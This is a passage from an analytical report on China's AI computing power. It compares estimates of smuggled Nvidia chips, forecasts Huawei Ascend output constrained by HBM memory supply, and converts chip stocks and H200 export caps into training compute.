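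Epoch AI combines the two methods by averaging their simulated totals, giving more weight to diversion. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure, because both simulations occasionally produce very large totals that pull the averages up. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging also narrows the interval. The interval's lower end of 290,000 is higher than that of either method alone.

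Some of this narrowing is probably unjustified. Averaging reduces uncertainty most when the errors are independent, but some of the chips that reporters saw on the Chinese market in 2025 may come from the same Supermicro servers that appear in the indictment. Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, which is hard to reconcile with a diversion interval that starts at 180,000. Around 200,000 seems safer as a cautious lower limit.

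The other two public estimates are CNAS's and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Their headline numbers, 140,000 and 452,000, look very different from Epoch AI's 660,000, but CNAS counted chips rather than H100-equivalents and covered only 2024. ChinaTalk modelled 2025 and added CNAS's figure for the year before. Epoch AI's comparison puts the medians side by side:

| Period | Earlier estimate: chips | Earlier estimate: H100-equivalents | Epoch AI: chips | Epoch AI: H100-equivalents |
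|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 103,000 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 312,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | 378,000 | 452,000 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

(The earlier H100-equivalents for the two years don't add up to 452,000 because ChinaTalk treats all of CNAS's chips as H100s or H200s, while Epoch AI's conversion assumes that a third of them were older, weaker A100s.)

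Epoch AI's estimates of smuggled computing power are about 1.5 times the earlier ones, from CNAS for 2024 and ChinaTalk for 2025. Epoch AI estimates 24% more chips for 2024, which explains about half of that year's gap, and 30% more for 2025, which explains somewhat more than half. Part of the gap also comes from the mix of chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83% were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% for CNAS. For 2025, it assumes more Blackwell chips than ChinaTalk does, and a B200, the main Blackwell model, counts as about 2.5 H100s.

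All three intervals overlap widely, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems because the estimates share sources. Epoch AI based much of its resale model on CNAS's work, and ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS. The Supermicro indictment also affected both later estimates. It raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000.

### Does smuggling come in waves?

China's AI progress to date already reflects a steady flow of smuggled chips, so only a sudden increase in smuggling could contribute to a capability jump. The best candidate so far is the spring and summer of 2025, when the US had banned H20 exports to China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips into China between April and July, and that one dealer accounted for nearly $400 million of it. Epoch AI estimates that $1 billion corresponds to about 24,000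 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. The $510 million in the Supermicro indictment falls in the same months, and some of that hardware may also be counted in the $1 billion.

The ban was one cause, since it gave buyers a reason to look elsewhere. Blackwell chips were also becoming widely available then, and the Supermicro defendants seem to have been racing a deadline. Fortune (2026) quotes a message from the indictment about an order of 512 B200s: "Let us run fast before May 13!"

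The move to Blackwell chips greatly increased smuggled computing power on its own. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their combined computing power tripled, because the average chip was about 1.8 times as powerful. A new generation of chips can therefore sharply increase smuggled computing power even if smugglers move no more chips than before. In November 2026, a Shanghai company pledged a rack of 72 newer Blackwell Ultra chips as security for a loan, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, though it is unclear how the rack reached China.

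Epoch AI's quarterly figures can't show whether smuggling came in waves, because the quarterly pattern largely reflects how Epoch AI made the estimates. It spread the 2024 total across the year in line with H100 production, and for 2025 it raised the assumed maximum sales per dealer during the ban because of the press reports.

Relaxing the rules should reduce smuggling, because a company that can buy a chip legally doesn't need to pay a smuggler's premium. Grey-market demand appeared to fall when the US lifted its H20 ban in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports, and it is unclear whether smuggling recovered. When licensed chips replace smuggled ones, China gains less computing power than the licensed shipments contain. If 50,000 licensed H200s replaced 20,000 smuggled B200s, China's computing power would not change. In practice, H200s would replace only some of the smuggled B200s,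 because buyers still can't get Blackwell chips such as the B200 legally and the H200 is a poor substitute.

Enforcement can cut the flow abruptly when a few networks carry most of it. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after American investigators asked for its sales records. Enforcement also changes the share of smuggling that is detected, so prosecution counts are hard to interpret. If investigators went from catching a quarter of smuggling to catching half, the volume in known cases would double even if the flow stayed the same. By November 2026 American prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations since Trump returned to office, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The charges could reflect more smuggling or better policing, and several of the cases concern shipments from 2024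 and 2025. Grey-market prices and gaps in Malaysia's trade data may better show when smuggling rose, since they don't depend on when prosecutors act.

### Who receives the chips

If a hundred laboratories each buy 300 smuggled chips, they have 30,000 in total, but none can train a model on more than 300, because the chips used in a training run have to be in one cluster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek*, companies like DeepSeek need tens of thousands of chips. Smaller research institutions manage with tens or hundreds. Many of the dealers in the 2024 press reports served buyers of that smaller size. One dealer said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and many dealers sold only dozens a month.

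Supermicro and Megaspeed dominate the known cases, but large schemes may be easier to detect. Suppose investigators have found 80% of the volume in schemes of that size and 10% of the rest. With the same corrections as before, the total would be about 400,000 H100-equivalents, including about 160,000 from large schemes. Applying Epoch AI's single detection rate of 25% to all schemes would put more than 500,000 in large schemes. The choice of assumption affects the estimated number of chips that could support a large training run much more than it affects the total.

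Even a bulk order may not go to an AI developer. One broker on Epoch AI's list arranged $120 million worth of servers, containing 2,400 chips, for a maker of electrical appliances. Other bulk orders go to companies that rent out computing power. Such a company can rent a whole cluster to one developer or divide it among hundreds of customers. The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes one of these companies, Century Litong, which leased up to 512 servers in 2024, mostly for one Shanghai complex. The records don't show whether the chips were restricted. ChinaTalk also questions large clusters of smuggled chips because Nvidia would not service them if they broke down. It is unclear how well other engineers could do so.

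Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* repeats a report that the Supermicro servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving banned Nvidia hardware. If the report is right, one of China's leading AI developers may have obtained more computing power from this one scheme than the 75,000 H200s that the US government later cleared it to buy would provide.

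## Forecasting a domestic production ramp

A restricted state can also try to make its own AI chips. China's main effort is Huawei's Ascend line, which accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power the country produces, according to Epoch AI. Huawei designs the chips but depends on other companies for their parts, so a production forecast has to track the supply of those parts.

A foundry prints many copies of a processor, called dies, on each silicon wafer. Some of them don't work, and the share that do is the yield. A packaging plant then joins the working dies (two per chip in Huawei's recent models) to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply them with data, and ruins some of the assemblies along the way. The number of finished chips is therefore

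packaging yield × the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

and multiplying by each chip's performance gives the output in H100-equivalents. Extra dies add nothing to the total when memory is the scarcer part.

### Dies against memory

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that SMIC, Huawei's main foundry, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer has room for about 80 dies the size of those in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. If Huawei gets 20,000 wafers a month and 40% of the dies work, which fits the yield of under half that Blablová and Rahman reported, it would have 7.7 million working dies a year, enough for 3.8 million chips at two dies each.

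The memory has to come from CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, which has only just begun to make HBM. Patel and colleagues expected about 2 million stacks from it in 2026. A 910C needs eight, so that is enough for 250,000 chips. If Huawei also had the 13 million stacks that Chinese firms bought abroad before the United States restricted HBM in December 2024, it could make nearly 1.9 million. With unlimited memory it could make all 3.8 million. The same dies give totals that differ by a factor of 15, and in the first case Huawei could lose nine-tenths of its wafers without losing a single chip. (Packaging reduces each total further. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of assemblies survive it.)

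Beijing seems to agree that memory is the scarce part. According to Patel and colleagues, it asked Washington in the 2025 trade talks to relax the HBM controls but didn't ask for better lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

Others think SMIC is the tighter limit. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, point to the number of companies competing for the same wafers. DeepSeek's founder expects the shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity to last through 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. SMIC's capacity may also be much smaller than SemiAnalysis thought. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* puts China's output of relatively advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers, and the Journal's figure for 2025 is about 30,000 a month.

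Even the lowest of these figures is enough for Huawei's current output. Making the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take roughly 5,500 wafers a month at the yields assumed here. That is over a quarter of 20,000, so SMIC's capacity could become the limit fairly soon if Huawei obtains more memory, particularly as phone chips and Huawei's competitors need wafers too.

### Huawei's output in 2026

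Epoch AI's September 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap estimates production separately for each source of memory. The last column divides the study's total of 880,000 H100-equivalents among those sources.

| Chip | Memory | Chips made in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
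| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

By the same estimate, Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's share is a little under 4%. At the most favourable end of Epoch AI's range, it is 6%. Only about a seventh of Huawei's computing power uses Chinese HBM, and over two-fifths depends on foreign memory.

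The total agrees with the Journal's report that Huawei planned to make about 1.5 million chips, twice as many as in 2025. But the newer chips are weaker, so computing power grows by only about 50% from 2025, when production was about 580,000 H100-equivalents by the same conversion.

The estimate for Chinese HBM may still be too high. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, from late November, found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. Huawei says it designs its own HBM but doesn't name the manufacturer. CXMT planned only limited production of HBM3E, a more advanced generation, by the end of the year. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* puts CXMT's yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. If the 240,000 chips are delayed until 2027, Huawei's 2026 output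 falls to about 760,000 H100-equivalents.

### Stockpiles

Much of Huawei's growth in 2024 and 2025 came from parts it could not replace. It obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of US rules, some through a shell company. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million HBM stacks, including 7 million in the month after the US announced its HBM controls and before they took full effect.

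A stockpile like this raises output until it runs out, and then output falls. Patel and colleagues expected Ascend production to drop from 805,000 chips in 2025 to between 250,000 and 300,000 in 2026, when Huawei would have to rely on CXMT for HBM. Their forecast was close for Chinese HBM, if Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 is right, but too low for total production, because some foreign memory lasted into 2026 and Huawei designed the 950PR to work without scarce HBM.

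The 950PR made up for the shortage more in number of chips than in usefulness. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale services. The 950PR moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei intends the 950PR mainly for reading a user's prompt, the stage of inference that depends less on memory speed. It is much less useful for generating the answer.

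In Epoch AI's model, the stockpile runs out in 2026, which would remove most of the 910Cs. To replace all 340,000 of their H100-equivalents in 2027, Huawei would need nearly four times as much computing power from chips with Chinese HBM as in 2026. CXMT's expansion might be barely enough to allow this. In the SemiAnalysis figures used in the study, CXMT devotes 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027. Huawei's total output could therefore stall in 2027 even as Chinese memory production grows very fast. Anyone who extrapolated from 2024 and 2025 would have mistaken the use of stockpiled parts for growth in domestic production.

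When a stockpile runs out, only new production falls. The chips already in data centres keep working, so China's stock of computing power still grows, but more slowly.

### Why the limit shifts from memory to performance

With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to reach just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's. The gap to Nvidia is the product of two factors, the amount of usable memory and the computing power that each company gets from a gigabyte of it:

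- In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a gap of nearly 200.
- In 2028, it has 11 times as much and gets 9 times as much per gigabyte, for a gap of about 100.

CXMT's growth explains the first change, and the second comes from Nvidia's chips improving faster than Huawei's. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's flagship in 2028 will perform 38 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second with 256 gigabytes of memory. Huawei's Ascend 960 should perform about 4 quadrillion with 288 gigabytes. Each Huawei chip would therefore use slightly more memory than Nvidia's while running at about a tenth of the speed.

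SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced kind, so it fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does. Huawei could pair more dies with each gigabyte of memory, but it would then need more of SMIC's wafers.

Smuggled memory wouldn't close the gap either. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its entire domestic supply in 2028, it would produce roughly 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output. The memory would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI calls the quantity implausible. The 11 million figure may also be too high, because the estimate assumes that SMIC and the packaging plants could keep up. If an Ascend 960 contains twice as much silicon as a 950, which is likely because the two share a manufacturing process, that output would take about 55,000 wafers a month, compared with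 the 80,000 that SemiAnalysis forecast for all of SMIC in 2027.

Huawei's output with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028 if one counts memory speed instead of operations, so the 1% figure understates how useful the chips will be for inference.

### Other forecasts and Huawei's own plans

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published an earlier comparison, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, that starts from chip counts instead of memory. It gives a median case based on the highest public estimates and an aggressive case with twice as many chips.

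| Forecast | Huawei chips, 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | Under 3% in 2026, 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, aggressive | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only from 2026 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | no figure | no figure |
| Epoch AI, all memory | 800,000 | 1.5 million | no figure | Under 4% in 2026 |

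McGuire considered 800,000 chips in 2025 very generous because the US Commerce Department had estimated 200,000, but both later rows of the table also show about 800,000. His conclusion hardly depends on this figure, because Nvidia's output grows so fast that Huawei's share falls even in the aggressive case. He calculates that if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

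He is less convincing about the Ascend 950, which is slower than the 910C. He suggests that Huawei may be struggling to make powerful chips in China at all. Epoch AI attributes the lower speed to Huawei shrinking the dies, from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, to improve the yield. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and if defects are spread evenly, the yield falls exponentially with area. A process that yields 40% at the old size would yield about 58% at the new one. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer makes about 41 chips instead of 16. Although each chip is weaker, a wafer of 950s provides roughly two-thirds more computing power than a wafer of 910Cs.

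The optimistic forecasts mostly describe targets. In August 2025, RCR Wireless' *China aims to triple AI chip output* (2025) relayed a report of new factories dedicated to Huawei and a plan for SMIC to double its 7-nanometre output in 2026. People familiar with Huawei's plans called a tripling unrealistic, according to MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*, which repeats a Bloomberg report. Their assessment looks right so far. The same report gives Huawei's 2026 target as up to 1.6 million dies, including dies already in stock. That is enough for at most 800,000 two-die chips, so reading "dies" as "chips" would double the forecast.

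The targets for 2030 are far larger. KrASIA's sources describe targets of 100,000 advanced wafers within one or two years and another 500,000 of capacity by 2030, though it is unclear where the equipment would come from. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, which assumes an enormous expansion of memory production, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia would still make about seven times as many, even if its output had not grown since 2028.

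Huawei has also brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960. It now plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, puts the training version three quarters ahead of schedule, but notes that Huawei admits it can't meet demand. While memory is scarce, an earlier launch might reduce total computing power. The 960 should be twice as fast as the 950DT, but its planned 288 gigabytes of memory are three times the 96 that Epoch AI expects in this year's 950DTs. With the same supply of memory, Huawei would then produce a third less computing power, unless it also sells a version with less memory.

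### A slope or a jump

Whether Huawei's production could cause a capability jump depends on how much it adds to China's existing stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Huawei's 2026 output would add 44% to that. If its output then doubled every year, which is faster than Epoch AI expects through 2028, it would add 61% in 2027 and 76% in 2028. The stock would grow faster each year, but it would less than double in each of them.

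Chip factories take time to equip and bring to volume production. CXMT's new Shanghai plant was due to install its tools in the second half of 2026 and reach volume production in 2027. Epoch AI assumes another five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend chip. Relaxed equipment controls would therefore raise output gradually, over several years. Growth in those years could be much faster, and the 2030 scenario implies that Huawei's output would nearly quadruple two years in a row.

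A new manufacturing process is also unlikely to cause a jump before 2030. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20%. China has reportedly begun mass-producing its own immersion lithography machines, which could help SMIC expand, but Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that these machines need more steps than EUV machines and can't print such fine patterns. Huawei's more ambitious plan is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of processor circuits on another to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei plans to practise on phone chips before first using the technique in an Ascend chip in 2030.

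Improvements in memory could raise output faster, because memory is the bottleneck. If CXMT raised its HBM3E yield from 20–30% to SK Hynix's 70%, it would get about 2.3 to 3.5 times as many usable stacks from the same wafers. Another possible route is an HBM stack made by bonding five whole wafers, which Huawei has designed, according to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), a Russian report on a conference programme. That method makes it hard to discard bad dies before stacking. If 80% of the dies on each wafer worked and the design had no spare circuits, only about a third of the stacks would work. The method could eventually be a breakthrough, but probably not soon.

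A large delivery of foreign HBM would raise production fastest. A second rush as large as the one in 2024 would supply about 1.6 million 910Cs, or 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is nearly two-thirds of China's stock at the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were not a constraint. That would roughly triple the 2025 stock within a year, and it is by far the most plausible way for domestic production to cause a jump.

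Even if Washington lifted the HBM controls, there might not be enough memory for sale. Five million 910Cs need 40 million HBM stacks, three times what China accumulated before the controls. Samsung had so much HBM to sell in 2024 because it had failed to win over Western AI chipmakers, but by July 2026 it was expanding sales of newer HBM. SK Hynix told investors in the autumn that demand was overwhelming supply. Chinese buyers would have to outbid Nvidia and its competitors.

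Even if China's supply of AI chips grows gradually, a single laboratory's supply can jump. So far Huawei seems to be spreading its chips widely. By September 2026 it had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", its large linked systems, to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne. Huawei didn't give their sizes, but if each had 384 chips, like its CloudMatrix system, the average customer would have about 1,000 chips. If Beijing directed a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output to a single developer, that developer would get 88,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly nine times the computing power of the 10,000 H200s that several large internet companies had each imported by November, though software problems would reduce the advantage.

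## Converting an inflow into training compute

China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the United States had about 14 million. The tens of thousands of H200s that Beijing had let in by November 2026 increased China's stock by 2% or 3%. Several think tanks calculated a much larger potential increase from legal sales, 250%, because they assumed far more chips than have arrived and compared them with one year's supply instead of China's existing stock.

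### How much compute each country had

The figure of 2 million follows from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which puts the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents at about a third of China's total. Because the smuggling estimate is so uncertain, it helps to check the total in other ways. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so their share was about 1 million. That excludes smuggled chips and every Chinese design except Huawei's. Adding 660,000 for smuggling and about 200,000 for the smaller Chinese chipmakers, from a count by ChinaTalk, gives about 1.9 million. The import data suggest that about 10% of AI compute is in China, which would be 2 million H100-equivalents if the world total is 20 million.

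ChinaTalk's count is 460,000 H100-equivalents bought legally abroad, 452,000 smuggled and 904,000 made in China, or 1.8 million altogether. Adding about a million that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres gives its headline figure of 2.8 million, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech in which the speaker claimed 1.59 million petaflops for the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) If the speaker meant 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s.

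These counts share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk also reached 2.8 million H100-equivalents by estimating how much compute Chinese AI services and training runs need. It put that need at a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20% of the whole fleet is in use. If 40% were in use, the estimate would be 1.4 million, and if 10% were, it would be 5.6 million.

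Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a possible range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. Distance probably doesn't prevent Chinese developers from using these chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts that they can, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres, but the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other, so it matters little how far away the engineers are. Rented chips should therefore be counted in the baseline for any laboratory that trains on them. If the American restrictions of November 2026 cut off a million of them, China would need a million new ones to make up the loss.

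The United States had 72% of the 20 million, or 14.4 million, about seven times China's stock. Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* puts the US and Chinese shares at 74% and 14% for mid-2025, a ratio of about five. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* assumes a three-month lag between sale and operation, which leaves about 16 million chips working worldwide at the end of 2025. It estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million. Google owned about 5 million, more than twice as many as all of China.

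### From chips to a training run

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it uses:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run actually achieves. An H200 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If 100,000 of them run for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the total is

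100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

This run would take 216 million chip-hours, about 77 times what DeepSeek reported for V3 on H800s, which have the same peak speed as the chips in this run. The largest published estimates of training compute for a known model are around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). The Institute for Progress report *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) states that xAI's Colossus site held 200,000 H100s and H200s in June 2025. By the formula, those chips could perform 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which is close to the Grok 4 estimates.

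The best models of late 2026 are harder to compare because developers now disclose little about their training runs. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, and McGuire estimates 4.2 times a year since 2018. If growth continued at those rates after Grok 4, the largest runs would have reached 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, about ten times what 100,000 H200s could do in 90 days.

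The table applies the same assumptions to other quantities of chips, and supposes each time that one developer has all of them.

| H200s in a single 90-day run | Operations |
|---|---|
| 10,000 (what several Chinese internet companies had each imported by November 2026) | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 75,000 (the usual American approval for one buyer from one supplier) | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 890,000 (a common estimate of the American export cap) | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
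| 3 million (McGuire's scenario for 2026) | 9 × 10²⁷ |

The peak speed needs care because chipmakers quote several. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) gives the H200 3,958 trillion operations a second, four times the figure used here. It counts 8-bit operations, which are twice as fast, and doubles the result again by assuming that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, which ordinary training does not allow. TechInsights divides this number by 296 trillion for the H20 and concludes that the H200 is 13 times as powerful, but the H20 figure does not assume any skipping. Without that assumption for either chip, the ratio is 6.7.

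Training in 8-bit arithmetic could roughly double the 3 × 10²⁶ figure if utilisation stayed the same. IFP reports that most models up to 2025 still used 16-bit arithmetic.

A larger correction lowers the estimate, because laboratories don't spend all their computing power on the final run of their next model. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) says that leading laboratories probably use most of their development compute for internal research. IFP also cites a forecast that inference will take up to two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026. If a developer with 100,000 H200s used two-thirds of them to serve customers and half of the rest for experiments, only a sixth would be left for the final run, which would shrink to 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Beijing's guidance to use H200s for training would raise that share.

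### One year's supply or the whole stock

Most forecasts of what H200 sales would do for China start from the January 2026 rule, which limits exports of a chip to half the number American customers have bought. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s and that 85% went to the United States, so China could buy 850,000. AMD's chips bring the cap to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. IFP assumes an American share of 75% and gets about 817,000 chips, with a ceiling of a million. McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, assumes that all 2 million went to American customers and gets a million H200s. These differences are small, but CNAS and McGuire also calculate that the cap would at least double if officials licensed every type of chip the rule covers.

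The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calculates the cap's effect on China in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*. It estimates that 890,000 chips would increase China's "total processing power" by over 250% relative to a "projected 2026 baseline". An increase that large implies a baseline equivalent to at most about 356,000 H200s, less than a fifth of the compute China already had. So IAPS must be comparing the chips with the compute China would add in 2026 without them. McGuire makes that comparison explicitly, estimating that a million H200s would increase the compute China installs in 2026 by 250% compared with relying solely on domestic chips.

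The 879,000 chips that Washington had approved by May 2026 add very different percentages to different baselines. (The calculation counts each approved chip as one H100-equivalent, which slightly understates AMD's.)

| Baseline | H100-equivalents | Increase from 879,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| China's additions in 2026, as IAPS's percentage implies | 350,000 | 250% |
| China's output in 2026, according to CNAS | 390,000 | 225% |
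| China's output in 2026, from Epoch AI's later estimate | 1.1 million | 80% |
| Stock in China at the end of 2025 | 2 million | 44% |
| The same stock plus rented chips, from ChinaTalk | 2.8 million | 31% |

Much of the fall from 250% to 80% comes from better information about Chinese factories. CNAS averaged two early forecasts, one of which put Huawei's output at only 300,000 chips because of the memory shortage. Epoch AI's September estimate for Huawei was 880,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI computing power, so this implies a national total of about 1.1 million.

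The existing stock of chips is the better baseline for a capability jump, because developers can use their old chips alongside the new ones. The yearly additions matter for the trend. With 1.1 million H100-equivalents of its own chips and no imports or smuggling, China's stock would grow by 55% in 2026, and with another 879,000 it would grow by 99%. This is a clear acceleration, but far smaller than "250%" implies if read as growth in China's total stock.

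McGuire's earlier article, from December 2025, models shipments of 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. He calculates that the 2026 shipment alone would exceed what China could make in any year until 2028 or 2029. This too is a comparison with yearly production. Adding 3 million chips to the stock would make it two and a half times as large, the biggest increase in any of these scenarios. The January rule, issued after McGuire published, allows about a third as many chips as he assumed for 2026. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million, so the demand he assumed was not absurd.

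He also supposes that four companies split the chips equally and that each puts its whole share in one data centre. Each would then have 750,000 H200s in 2026, nearly three times as many as the largest data centre of the time. IAPS notes that 280,000 H200s would put DeepSeek level with xAI's Colossus 2 as of March 2026. These comparisons are a better guide to what one developer could train than a national percentage is, but they depend entirely on who gets the chips.

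### How number formats change the gap

IFP measures the American advantage over China instead of the increase in China's compute. It counts only chips produced in 2026. In its October 2025 report, American companies make the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, Nvidia's best Blackwell chip, and customers in the United States get three-quarters of them. China makes the equivalent of 167,000. With no exports or smuggling, the American advantage is therefore

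0.75 × 6.89 million ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

This is much larger than the sevenfold advantage in stock, because China's share of new production is smaller than its share of the chips already in use.

Two months later, in its report on the H200, IFP replaced 31 with a range of 21 to 49. It did so because a B300 can calculate with 4-bit numbers, while an H200 needs at least 8 bits. Four-bit arithmetic is faster but less precise. One B300 is worth about 2.5 H200s if both use 8 bits, and 7.6 if the B300 uses 4. IFP had based the 31 on the score in the export controls, which multiplies speed by the number of bits and makes one B300 worth 3.8 H200s.

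Counting only 8-bit operations gives a 21-fold American advantage. For the upper end of the range, IFP assumes that about 70% of American output can run 4-bit arithmetic at three times its 8-bit speed. That multiplies the American total by 2.4 (0.3 + 0.7 × 3) and raises the advantage to about 50-fold. China's total doesn't change, because neither Huawei's chips nor the H200 has this speedup. IFP found that AI companies were not yet using the extra speed for training, so the 21-fold figure better describes the gap in training compute, at least for 2025.

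With unlimited H200 sales, IFP's estimate of the US advantage falls to between 4.0 and 1.3 on 8-bit operations and between 6.7 and 2.1 on 4-bit operations. (Its summary combines these into one range, 6.7 to 1.2, with a slightly different lower end.) The ranges are wide mainly because they cover different amounts of Chinese buying. Even in the smallest case, Chinese companies spend as much as 26% of Nvidia's planned output would cost. H200s give them only about 70% as much training performance for the money, so they end up with roughly 2 million chips. That is more than twice the cap Washington set a month later, so these ratios don't describe the policy it adopted.

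The choice of format also affects an independent forecast of the AI chips China would acquire in 2026 through all routes. The forecast was 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000, and H200s making up about 60% of the total. The total is about 810,000 H100-equivalents measured by 8-bit operations, but 1.2 million measured by the export-control score. The H200 portion is 490,000 or 730,000 chips, respectively. A reader who compares the forecast with an 890,000-chip cap without converting the units would underestimate the forecast by a factor of two or more.

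### Training or inference

IAPS expects inference capacity to increase even more than training capacity, because the H200 has fast memory. It calculates that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek serve over 800 million users a month. The 3 × 10²⁶ training run above also uses 100,000 chips, and a chip can't do both jobs at once.

Whether H200s increase inference more also depends on the chips China already has. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, according to ChinaTalk. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because Nvidia slowed their processors, but ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for inference. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's stock for inference would be about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, and a shipment of H200s would be a smaller percentage increase.

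Comparisons between the H200 and newer American chips vary even more. Nvidia advertises a Blackwell system as 30 times better than the H200 at inference. IFP divides that by 2 because the comparison uses 4-bit numbers for Blackwell and 8-bit numbers for the H200, by 3.5 because the comparison assumes poor links between the H200s, and by 2.5 because H200s are cheaper. That leaves a factor of 1.7. The division by 3.5 assumes that Chinese companies can link H200s in larger groups than Nvidia now supports, which may not be easy.

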